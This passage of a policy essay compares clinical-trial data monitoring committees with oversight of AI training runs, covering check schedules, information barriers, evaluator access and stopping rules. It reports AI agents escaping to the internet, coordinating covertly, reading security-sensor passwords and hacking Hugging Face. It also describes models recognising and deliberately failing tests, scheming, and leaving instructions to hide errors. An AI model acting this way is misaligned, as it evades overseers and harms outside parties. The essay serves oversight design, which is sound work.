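The longer the gap between interim looks, the longer patients may keep taking a harmful drug. In a training run, a longer gap lets the model advance further before anyone tests it again.

### Calendar dates and event counts

Trials schedule interim looks by the calendar or by information fraction. The two can differ a lot because events build up unevenly. Suppose the invented heart trial enrols 5,000 patients at a steady rate over two years, about 4% of patients die each year, and the DMC meets every six months:

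| Month | Deaths so far (approximate) | Information fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 113 | 0.23 |
| 24 | 200 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.60 |
| 36 | 400 | 0.80 |
| 42 | 500 | 1.00 |

A committee that met only after every 100 deaths would first meet in month 17. Until then, nobody outside the trial would have compared the arms for harm.

Many trials therefore use both methods. The DMC meets every few months to review side effects, but it compares the main endpoint with the stopping boundary only when the number of events reaches a planned figure. If the meeting dates are fixed instead, the statistician uses alpha spending. In the HIV trial of ddI and ddC, the reviews between August 1991 and August 1992 fell at information fractions of 0.24, 0.48, 0.69 and 1.07. The last fraction is above 1 because the trial had passed its planned number of events.

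The results a DMC sees are usually several weeks old, because clinics have to send in their records, staff have to check them, and the statistician has to freeze a copy of the data and write the report.

A DMC can also hold an unplanned meeting, usually because a member, the chair or the independent statistician is worried about a side effect or because another trial has reported harm from a similar drug. The alpha-spending method allows an extra look prompted by outside news. A look prompted by the trial's own results can raise the error rate, but the committee can avoid this by reviewing only harm at that meeting. Some charters instead set aside some alpha, such as 0.0001, for each extra look, so stopping for benefit requires a z-statistic of about 3.9.

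### The FDA's real-time pilot

In April 2026 the FDA announced a programme that lets its scientists watch trial data as they arrive. TechTarget's *FDA moves toward real-time review of clinical trial data* describes the two cancer trials that began the programme, a phase II lymphoma trial run by AstraZeneca and a phase I lung cancer trial run by Amgen. The agency agreed with each sponsor beforehand which signals to report in real time, and it had already received and checked signals from AstraZeneca's trial. The FDA planned to choose participants for a larger pilot in August.

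The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reports that an FDA official, who was promoting the programme, estimated that the approach could shorten trials by 20% to 40%. Much of the time the agency hopes to save is spent on paperwork. Its commissioner said administrative tasks take up about 45% of the time between the first phase of testing and the application for approval.

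The pilot sends data to a regulator rather than an independent committee, and it covers early trials, where single events matter most. With a live feed, the FDA can learn of a patient's dangerous fever within hours instead of months. The feed cannot speed up a comparison between arms, because the heart trial will still have only 50 deaths after a year. Constant checks would also raise the type I error rate if the agency or a committee could stop a trial for benefit at any check.

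### Compute, steps or measured ability

A training run has no true information fraction, but a monitoring committee still needs a measure of how much the model has changed since the last check. The committee could use the amount of compute used, the number of reinforcement learning steps or the model's measured ability.

Compute is the easiest measure to plan around, because the developer knows the budget before the run starts. During pretraining, a model improves by roughly similar amounts each time its compute is multiplied by the same factor, so it makes some sense to space checks at equal multiples, though this leaves long gaps late in the run. If a 100-day run uses compute at a steady rate, checks at each fourfold increase, counted back from the end, fall on about days 2, 6 and 25, leaving the final 75 days without a check. Checks at each doubling fall on about days 13, 25 and 50, which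 still leaves the second half of the run unchecked.

Compute is a poor measure for scheduling checks in post-training, when a model can gain a lot of ability from comparatively little compute. A committee could count reinforcement learning steps instead, but steps have no standard size, and one developer's step may contain many more attempts or much longer tasks than another's.

Measured ability is the trigger closest to what the committee cares about. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, suggests testing a model when it passes the previous best score on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release. It also suggests testing after significant changes to the system and after outside advances that could bring out more of a model's ability. OpenAI's leaders have proposed something similar for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before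 labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news analysis, reports that developers would have to show at each successive threshold that their safeguards were adequate. OpenAI has not defined the first threshold.

A capability trigger needs a low-compute test to show when a full check is due, and it fails if the model deliberately scores low on that test. The safest schedule would use all three measures and run a full check whenever any one of them reaches its limit.

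### Intervals in safety frameworks

Early frameworks timed assessments by multiples of effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as if they were extra computing. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. A new model that used exactly four times the effective compute of the last assessed model would have reached the threshold at the end of its run.

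Anthropic dropped this rule in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The reports cover all the models it has released, and any internal models it judges to add significant risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, describes them as assessments of its models at the time of publication. Their timing therefore depends on the calendar, not on the progress of a training run.

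The table gives Anthropic's current rule. The rows for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Naver, a South Korean internet company, come from the versions METR compared in December 2025.

| Developer | When it assesses models |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Before release; at a checkpoint during development if its forecasts point to severe risk; a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release |
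| Google DeepMind | Before a new model's first release, then after a material gain in ability; automated tests may follow a pretraining or post-training run |
| Microsoft | Quick tests during pretraining, after it and before release, and at least every six months; fuller tests if the quick ones show frontier abilities |
| Amazon | During training and before release, with no stated interval |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold |

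Microsoft makes the clearest commitment to test during a run, but it could meet its six-month limit with one quick test in all of pretraining. OpenAI says only that risk assessment "may take place" during development. It added the reviews between stages after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, and during training it also tests how well people and software can monitor a model's reasoning.

Developers that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to run light, often automated evaluations at suitable points throughout a model's life. The code suggests defining these points by time, training compute or stage of development, but gives no numbers. Signatories must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. They must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. If they find the risk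 unacceptable, or expect it to become unacceptable soon, they must reduce it before continuing development.

The Act on which the code is based has a gap for models that a company does not release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the Act's duties to secure a model and report serious incidents begin only when the model goes on the market. California's Senate Bill 53 comes closer to covering unreleased models, because large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

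### How old a result is when it arrives

Outside evaluators have had from less than a week to more than 20 working days to test a model before release. Shorter tests leave less time to build tools, rerun failed attempts and adapt to a new model, so they are more likely to miss an ability. Cost can also delay testing. One evaluator told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that to test properly for the most serious hacking skills, his team would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

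In the earlier example, a model solved 13%, 19% and 26% of hacking tasks at the last three of five checkpoints, and the limit was 20%. Suppose the run lasts 100 days and the developer saves a checkpoint every 20. If testing the third checkpoint takes a week, the result arrives on day 67, when the model being trained can already solve about 15%. If it takes 20 working days, the result arrives on day 88. The reported score would still be 13%, but the model would by then solve about 22%, which is above the limit.

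Developers can shorten the delay from testing by preparing the evaluation on earlier checkpoints, so that testers need only adapt it. An e-value test can also stop early when the evidence is clear. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) proposes that companies state before a run how they will monitor it, who will do the testing and how many weeks the testers will have. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish similar figures.

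### Pausing the run or testing alongside it

Trials usually keep enrolling and treating patients while the DMC reviews the data. Statisticians call the results that arrive after the cut-off "overrunning" and have methods for adding them to the final analysis. Some small early trials pause enrolment between stages, because each new patient might receive a useless or harmful drug.

Pausing a training run at every look avoids stale results, but four one-week pauses would add 28 days to the 100-day run. The developer would lose less than 28 days of computing, since it can use the idle chips for the evaluation or other work.

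The risk of continuing depends on the stage. During pretraining the model only predicts text, so the main danger is that someone steals a copy that is more capable than the tests have shown. During reinforcement learning the model may run programs and use tools, so it can do damage before the test results arrive.

A compromise is to let training continue to the next checkpoint but no further until the earlier result arrives. In the example, a one-week test would never delay the run, while a 20-working-day test of the third checkpoint would hold it at the fourth for eight days. The model would be at 19% when the result arrived, instead of 22%. The developer would have a strong reason to speed up testing, and the committee would have to make sure that the testing did not become less thorough.

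### Why the final checkpoint is too late

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argues that testers should examine the whole training run. It wrote on 29 September 2026 that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, had already told Axios that public release was no longer the important barrier to harm.

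Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) is about scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals and hides this from its developers. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and testers cannot understand its reasoning. A model may meet neither condition partway through training but both by the end. If a developer sees alarming reasoning and trains the model to produce nicer-looking reasoning, this may remove the evidence without removing the goal.

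A final checkpoint does not show how earlier checkpoints behaved, so testers need the earlier copies or the logs. Trials have less of this problem because the final analysis still includes every early death.

Apollo Research says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in practice. It also plans to run these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. But two of its practical points do not depend on scheming. Developers could already run an outsider's fixed set of tests on their own intermediate checkpoints, and they can do this while training continues, so the tests need not delay a release as last-minute testing does.

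### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are copies of a model carrying out tasks with software tools, broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The main model responsible was one OpenAI had built for internal research and did not intend to release, so it would never have had a pre-release test. The chronology comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the 27 June alert, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) took from the company's technical report.

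| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal system |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team notices the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the shared system, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
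| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the system; agents regain internet access and begin exchanging messages again |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

About eight weeks passed between the internal team's observation and the discovery of what it meant. The break-in came roughly six weeks after that observation and two weeks after the June alert. The staff who handled the July security incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were, so they repaired the system and let the evaluations resume.

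OpenAI's staff looked at least twice and carried on, so more frequent looks would not have been enough. They needed a rule requiring them to halt in response to what they saw, or at least to report it to someone who could compare the observations. A committee that met monthly and received every such observation might have made the connection in June. A committee that read a report every six months could have missed the whole ten-week sequence.

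OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs should have led to a faster response. It has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who must respond and who can stop a run. It also paused some training.

### Scheduled looks and automatic halts

Some warning signs in the incident were gradual. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model, it found that complicated cheating and forbidden communication between agents had become more common as the run went on. A committee could have seen that trend at scheduled looks, for instance with a CUSUM. Scheduled looks also suit abilities such as hacking or helping to make a weapon, which take testers days of elicitation to measure.

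Periodic checks do not suit an agent that breaks out of its test environment, because the damage may be done within hours. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the continuous monitoring the company now requires whenever its strongest models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Simple detectors check every fragment of text the model produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

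This rule requires a justification for continuing, as does the stricter boundary for dangerous abilities, but it could still leave an agent an hour to act. OpenAI has since gone further, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Work now halts automatically if monitoring shows that a model in training has reached the internet, and the model's output stops within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

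OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Monitoring also produces false alarms. If a model makes a million attempts at tasks in a day and the monitor wrongly flags one in 100,000, staff will face ten false alarms a day. A second, slower check is therefore useful, and the company should reserve automatic halts for events that have no innocent explanation.

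OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after improving its monitoring with lessons from the incident, so the system may do worse against a new kind of misbehaviour. Axios reports that the agents had also read the passwords for OpenAI's security sensors. An automatic halt must therefore run on computers that the model cannot reach.

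Human reviewers are still needed to catch what the software misses. The Next Web reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, independently investigated the incident and found that the agents evaded automated security checks but put less effort into avoiding people.

| Hazard | How quickly it can do harm | Type of check |
|---|---|---|
| Growing ability to hack or help make weapons | Weeks or months | Scheduled tests of checkpoints |
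| More cheating or concealment as training continues | Weeks | Scheduled review of logs, with a CUSUM |
| Single odd events with several possible explanations | Unknown | Continuous recording, then review by people within days |
| Internet access, escape or theft of passwords | Minutes or hours | Continuous monitoring with an automatic halt |

### A specimen schedule

The specimen charter left its meeting dates to Annex B. With illustrative numbers, the annex might read:

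**Annex B: schedule of checks**

1. Before training. The developer gives the committee the planned dates, the compute budget, forecast scores for each evaluation and the number of days each will take.
2. Quick tests. The developer runs automated tests of general ability on a checkpoint every day.
3. Full tests. The evaluation group tests a checkpoint after each doubling of compute in pretraining and every 20 days throughout the run. It also does so whenever a quick test beats the best score of any earlier model.
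4. Waiting for results. Training may continue during a full test but may not pass the next scheduled checkpoint until the result arrives. If the model is using tools, training pauses as soon as the test begins.
5. Automatic halt. Software outside the model's reach stops the run if the model gains internet access, contacts agents from which it should be isolated or uses a password that nobody gave it.
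6. Reports. The committee hears of every automatic halt within a day. Every week it receives a list of the alerts that staff dismissed, with their reasons.
7. Unplanned meetings. The committee meets within two days of an automatic halt, or sooner if two members ask.

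## Giving the committee interim results and limiting who else sees them

A DMC has to see results that other people in the trial must not see. Trials therefore have rules, called an information barrier, that give the committee the figures for each arm and keep them from nearly everyone else until the trial ends. An AI developer already has all the results of its own training run, so a committee monitoring that run would need different rules.

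### The barrier in a trial

The independent statistician writes each interim report in two parts. The open part pools data from all arms and covers how the trial is running, such as how many patients have dropped out and how promptly the clinics send in their records. The sponsor receives this part and can pass it on to investigators and ethics boards. The closed part compares the arms, and only the committee members and the statistician read it.

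Committee meetings are divided the same way. Sponsor staff, investigators and FDA officials may attend an open session, where they can answer questions and tell the committee about related trials. They leave before the closed session, in which the members and the statistician discuss the comparison between treatment groups. The committee then gives the sponsor its recommendation, which can be a single sentence saying that the trial should continue as designed. If the committee recommends a change, FDA advises it to include only the minimum data the sponsor needs to decide.

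These rules usually apply even when doctors and patients know who is getting which treatment. Each clinic sees how its own patients do, but only the committee and its statistician see the totals for each arm.

A recommendation to continue reveals something about the interim results. Suppose the DMC of the invented heart trial always follows the O'Brien–Fleming boundary and stops when conditional power falls below 20%. If it recommends continuing at the third look, anyone who knows these rules can work out that the drug arm has between 6 and 44 fewer deaths than the placebo arm. The sponsor learns little from that, because the drug could still be nearly useless or very effective.

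Limiting who sees interim results prevents several kinds of bias. A sponsor who saw the drug finish just short of its boundary could extend the trial by another 100 deaths, giving the drug a sixth chance to cross by luck. In a trial without blinding, staff who had seen the interim results could favour the arm they expect to win when deciding whether a borderline case counts as a heart attack. FDA says that the people running a trial rarely need to know the interim comparison, so withholding it does little harm.

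The secrecy is also temporary. The committee or its statistician keeps the records, and once the trial is complete, FDA may ask for them and for the data behind each interim analysis.

### The LIGHT trial

LIGHT tested whether naltrexone-bupropion, a weight-loss drug sold as Contrave, raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease. Its maker, Orexigen, enrolled about 8,900 overweight people at risk of heart disease and planned to continue until 378 of them had one of these events. An interim analysis at a quarter of that number was meant only to let the FDA approve the drug while the trial continued, if the results ruled out a doubling of the risk.

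At that look, 59 patients on placebo and 35 on the drug had had an event. The FDA approved the drug in September 2014. In March 2015, while the trial was still running, Orexigen made the figures public through a patent and a filing with the US securities regulator. The figures suggested that the drug cut the risk of an event by about 41%. The z-statistic was about 2.5, but an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary would have required about 4.3 at that stage.

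Over the next quarter of the planned events, 43 more patients on placebo and 55 more on the drug had an event. That brought the totals to 102 and 90, a difference that chance could easily produce. After the disclosure, the academics leading the trial recommended ending it, and Orexigen agreed. They reported the results in *JAMA* in 2016 and concluded that the drug's safety for the heart remained uncertain and that determining it would require a new trial.

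The early lead would probably have faded even if no one had published it. The disclosure was harmful because it ended the trial, leaving the original question unanswered after thousands of people had taken part.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine trial

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had prevented 79% of symptomatic cases in a trial of about 32,000 people, most of them in the United States. The figure came from 141 cases recorded by 17 February. The trial's monitoring board, which had seen later data, wrote to the company and to the government agencies supporting the trial. It objected that the company had announced the older, more favourable figure when newer data pointed to between 69% and 74%.

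The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the objection public within a day. On 25 March, AstraZeneca published an analysis of 190 cases, which put the figure at 76%.

The dispute was over whether a sponsor could choose which data to announce. Nobody leaked confidential results, and the vaccine worked well on any of these figures. The board could object only because it had its own access to the current data rather than relying on the company's summary.

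### Who sees what in a training run

During a training run, the developer sees all the results and chooses which ones to give outsiders. If it announced an old or flattering score, as AstraZeneca did, outsiders would usually have no newer figure to compare it with.

Nobody could hide a model's abilities from the company training it, and trying to would be dangerous, because staff need to know at once if a model requires stronger protection. Blinding would still be useful in narrower ways, most simply for the people who grade the model's answers. Experts judging whether an answer gives a novice "meaningful" help could score a mixture of answers from several checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced each one. They would then be less likely to grade generously when a model was close to the limit.

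### Hidden test sets

A test loses its value once the training team tunes the model to it, which can happen without bad intent. If staff see which tasks the model failed, they may add similar ones to its training, and the score will rise faster than its general ability. On tests of dangerous abilities, the developer wants a low score, so staff who knew the 200 hacking tasks in the earlier example could train the model to refuse or fail them. Its score would then be poor evidence of how it would do on the other tasks in the pool.

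Staff who never see the tasks can still tune a model to its test score. A model that can solve exactly 20% of the task pool, which is the limit, has about a 2% chance of scoring low enough on 200 tasks to pass. If the developer makes ten such versions with slightly different training, and the evaluators test each one on separate tasks, the chance that at least one passes is about one in six. The committee should therefore test only the version that the developer intends to continue training, and tell the training team only whether it passed.

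Using each task only once would prevent staff from learning the test, but it could require many tasks. The specimen boundary allows up to 600 tasks for each test, so ten tests during a run could use 6,000.

The tasks are also hard to keep secret, because the model runs on the developer's computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls this the mutual privacy problem, since evaluators don't want to reveal their tests and developers don't want to hand over their models. The paper explores solutions based on cryptography and special hardware. In principle, a processor could run the test in a protected area of memory that neither side can read, and release only the score.

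That would conflict with the continuous monitoring that OpenAI now requires when its strongest models use tools, because the monitor has to read everything the model writes. A committee would probably have to let the developer's security software see the tasks but insist that the training team not see them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, just as a patient can after learning which treatment they are getting. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. It is difficult to prevent because tests often have recognisable features, such as tidy instructions, invented companies and an obvious way to succeed.

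Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort real conversations from test transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Developers have since released several generations of stronger models.

Recognising a test matters most if the model then behaves differently. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a form of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by withholding relevant information from the user. Covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% of tests to 0.4%. But the models often remarked in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and they acted covertly less often when they thought this, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

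Later findings are consistent with this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites a joint study with OpenAI in which models increasingly put their grader's preferences ahead of users' instructions as reinforcement learning continued. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from the user.

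Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, could make a stopping boundary fail. The model in the earlier example could solve 26% of hacking tasks at the fifth checkpoint, well over the 20% limit. If it recognised half of the tasks as tests and failed those on purpose, it would score 13%, which is low enough on 200 tasks for it to be wrongly classified as safe.

Evaluators can partly address the problem of models recognising tests by building tests from real work, or by checking how the model behaved in real use, where there are fewer signs of a test. They can also examine the model's internal workings. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's output mentioned a possible test in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. Researchers then suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and misbehaviour increased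 in some cases.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is easier, but it misses suspicions that the model doesn't write down. If safety must be proved before training continues, a charter could at least specify that a low score doesn't count as proof when the model's written reasoning often shows that it suspects a test.

### What a committee would need to see

Many outside evaluations have given testers only the model's answers to their questions, known as black-box access. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* summarises a joint paper with academic researchers, which argues that a rigorous audit needs more than this. A monitoring committee, or the evaluation group working for it, would need at least:

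- checkpoints from throughout the run, which the group can test with its own tools
- versions of the model without refusal training, because a model that declines to plan an attack may still be able to plan one
- logs of training, earlier tests and internal use, including the alerts that staff dismissed
- raw reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before it answers, because a tidied summary may leave out the suspicious sentence
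- training data and code, especially the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning, which show what behaviour the training encourages
- staff who can speak freely, because they know which results surprised them.

METR likewise argued in October that outside experts should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

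Developers have already shared some of this with outside evaluators. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside evaluations of early checkpoints going back to GPT-4, though these preceded a release and therefore came near the end of development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning. The report states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

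### Access at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to pilot a deeper form of access. According to CNA, the two could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. They found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which the company says it has fixed. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary.

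On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what they may receive, depending on the evaluation: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and discussions with staff. The list covers most of what a committee would need. It does not mention model versions without refusal training, although a checkpoint from early in post-training may have had little of it.

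Apollo Research has the longest stated assignment: six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages a model to undermine its developer's controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agrees on specific models and periods for each question. It can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable.

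Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one available only inside OpenAI, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

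METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run, it sets its own priorities and can sample checkpoints, training transcripts and monitoring records. This comes closest of the four assignments to what a monitoring committee would do. However, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

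### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic gave METR access a month earlier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues.

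METR's employee-level access is the highest of the programme's three levels. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* explains that evaluators at the middle level see less than METR but can publish without Anthropic's approval. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. When the programme began, METR was the only evaluator with employee-level access.

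The arrangements differ most in what the public can learn from them:

| Arrangement | What the developer can keep out of the public report | What the evaluators can say about the omissions |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive information within it | They could not disclose redactions independently |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential evidence, and information from staff that OpenAI will not confirm and Apollo cannot establish independently | How the omissions affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm something |
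| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |
| METR at Anthropic | Customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture | What kind of information Anthropic removed, and whether METR thinks it was justified |

Transluce's full findings will also go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a useful protection because a body above the company's management will see the results that Transluce cannot publish.

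### Criticism of the access

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

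This last rule would be a serious defect in a monitoring committee, because an employee with a worrying result is the person most likely to want to speak without the company knowing. The internal team that noticed early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in could have alerted a committee in one conversation.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved. Evaluators can at least report their conditions consistently, and Transluce will use AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, but says they do not meet Altman's promise. Mother Jones is more critical and objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor. It discloses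 that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Even with full access, six people cannot read everything a frontier developer produces. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, makes this objection to Anthropic's programme in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's six staff to spend most of their time keeping up.

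The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident supports him. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

A DMC avoids this problem by leaving the raw data to its independent statistician. Similarly, a monitoring committee of five could work part time if an embedded team read the logs and reported on them, as long as members could ask for the logs when a report seemed incomplete.

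### Trade secrets and security

Developers have real reasons to limit access. According to CNA, they worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Belfield explains that even basic facts about a training run can help a competitor. A rival could use the run's computing budget to roughly estimate the model's ability and cost, and might change its own release plans if it knew the run's dates. Anthropic adds that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors.

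Belfield proposes publishing a limited account and giving the full one to trusted parties, such as governments. He does not think this would be a great burden, because a company that has planned a training run already has the information. Competition law should not be an obstacle, as long as companies do not share the details privately with each other.

Drug companies have accepted a similar risk for decades. A DMC knows before anyone else whether a drug is working, which could be worth a great deal to a competitor or an investor. Sponsors still show the committee the full results, but they ask members to sign confidentiality agreements and restrict what they can pass on. The FDA recommends settling those agreements before the trial begins.

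By that standard, many of OpenAI's conditions are reasonable. Company devices, an on-site workspace, security checks on staff and the removal of trade secrets from published reports all limit how much confidential information gets out, as would a waiting period before an evaluator can join a rival. The committee also doesn't need its own copy of the model, which would be the most valuable thing to steal, because it can run its tests on checkpoints on the developer's computers.

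Other conditions are harder to defend on these grounds. An evaluator bound by a confidentiality agreement is no more likely to leak if the company doesn't choose which employees they talk to. A complete ban on publishing results about internal-only models is stricter than security requires, because a report could give a score without explaining how the model works. The ban also covers the kind of model that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

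Anthropic has much the same secrets and competitors as OpenAI, yet it lets METR publish without prior approval and removes only a few categories of information. This suggests that OpenAI could offer more and still be reasonably protected. The evidence is thin, because the programme began only in October and there has not yet been a serious dispute over what METR may publish.

### A specimen access list

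The specimen charter left the confidentiality rules to Annex C, which might read:

**Annex C: who may see what**

| Information | Committee and evaluation group | Training team | Developer's security staff | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private test tasks and the model's answers | Immediately | Not while the tasks remain in use | Only what the monitoring software flags | Not while the tasks remain in use |
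| Scores | Immediately | Only whether the model passed | Immediately | When the developer releases or abandons the model |
| Checkpoints, logs, reasoning traces, data and code | Throughout the run, on the developer's computers | As its work requires | As its work requires | No |
| What employees tell the committee | Immediately | No | Only if the employee agrees or someone is in immediate danger | Only if the employee agrees |

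1. Any employee may speak to the committee without permission, and the developer may not ask who has done so.
2. The evaluation group has continuous access, so a request for extra tests does not alert the training team.
3. If the developer withholds anything, it gives the committee its reasons in writing within two working days. The committee may publish the fact that the developer refused.
4. The committee treats missing evidence as a failure to prove safety.
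5. An outside archive keeps the complete record, including everything that the developer removes from published reports.

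## Deciding whether to stop when a boundary is crossed

When a result crosses a stopping boundary, the DMC decides what to recommend, and the trial doesn't end automatically. The DMC first checks the data, because late or faulty records may have produced the result, and weighs the other evidence.

### The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial (BHAT), sponsored by the US government's heart institute, tested whether propranolol, a beta-blocker that slows the heart, helped people live longer after a heart attack. The trial enrolled 3,837 patients from 1978 and compared the drug with placebo. Follow-up was due to end in June 1982. The trial's monitoring board chose the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, then a new method, partly because it requires very strong evidence to stop early.

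DeMets and colleagues report that the z-statistic passed 1.96 as early as October 1979, so an uncorrected rule would have stopped the trial two years before the board did. In April 1981 z was 2.34, just short of the boundary of 2.44. In another recent trial, a similar drug, timolol, had cut deaths among heart attack survivors from 16.2% to 10.4%. The board still recommended continuing, because the patients on placebo were not missing a proven treatment. Every BHAT patient was at least six months past the heart attack by then, and nobody had evidence that starting a beta-blocker so late would help.

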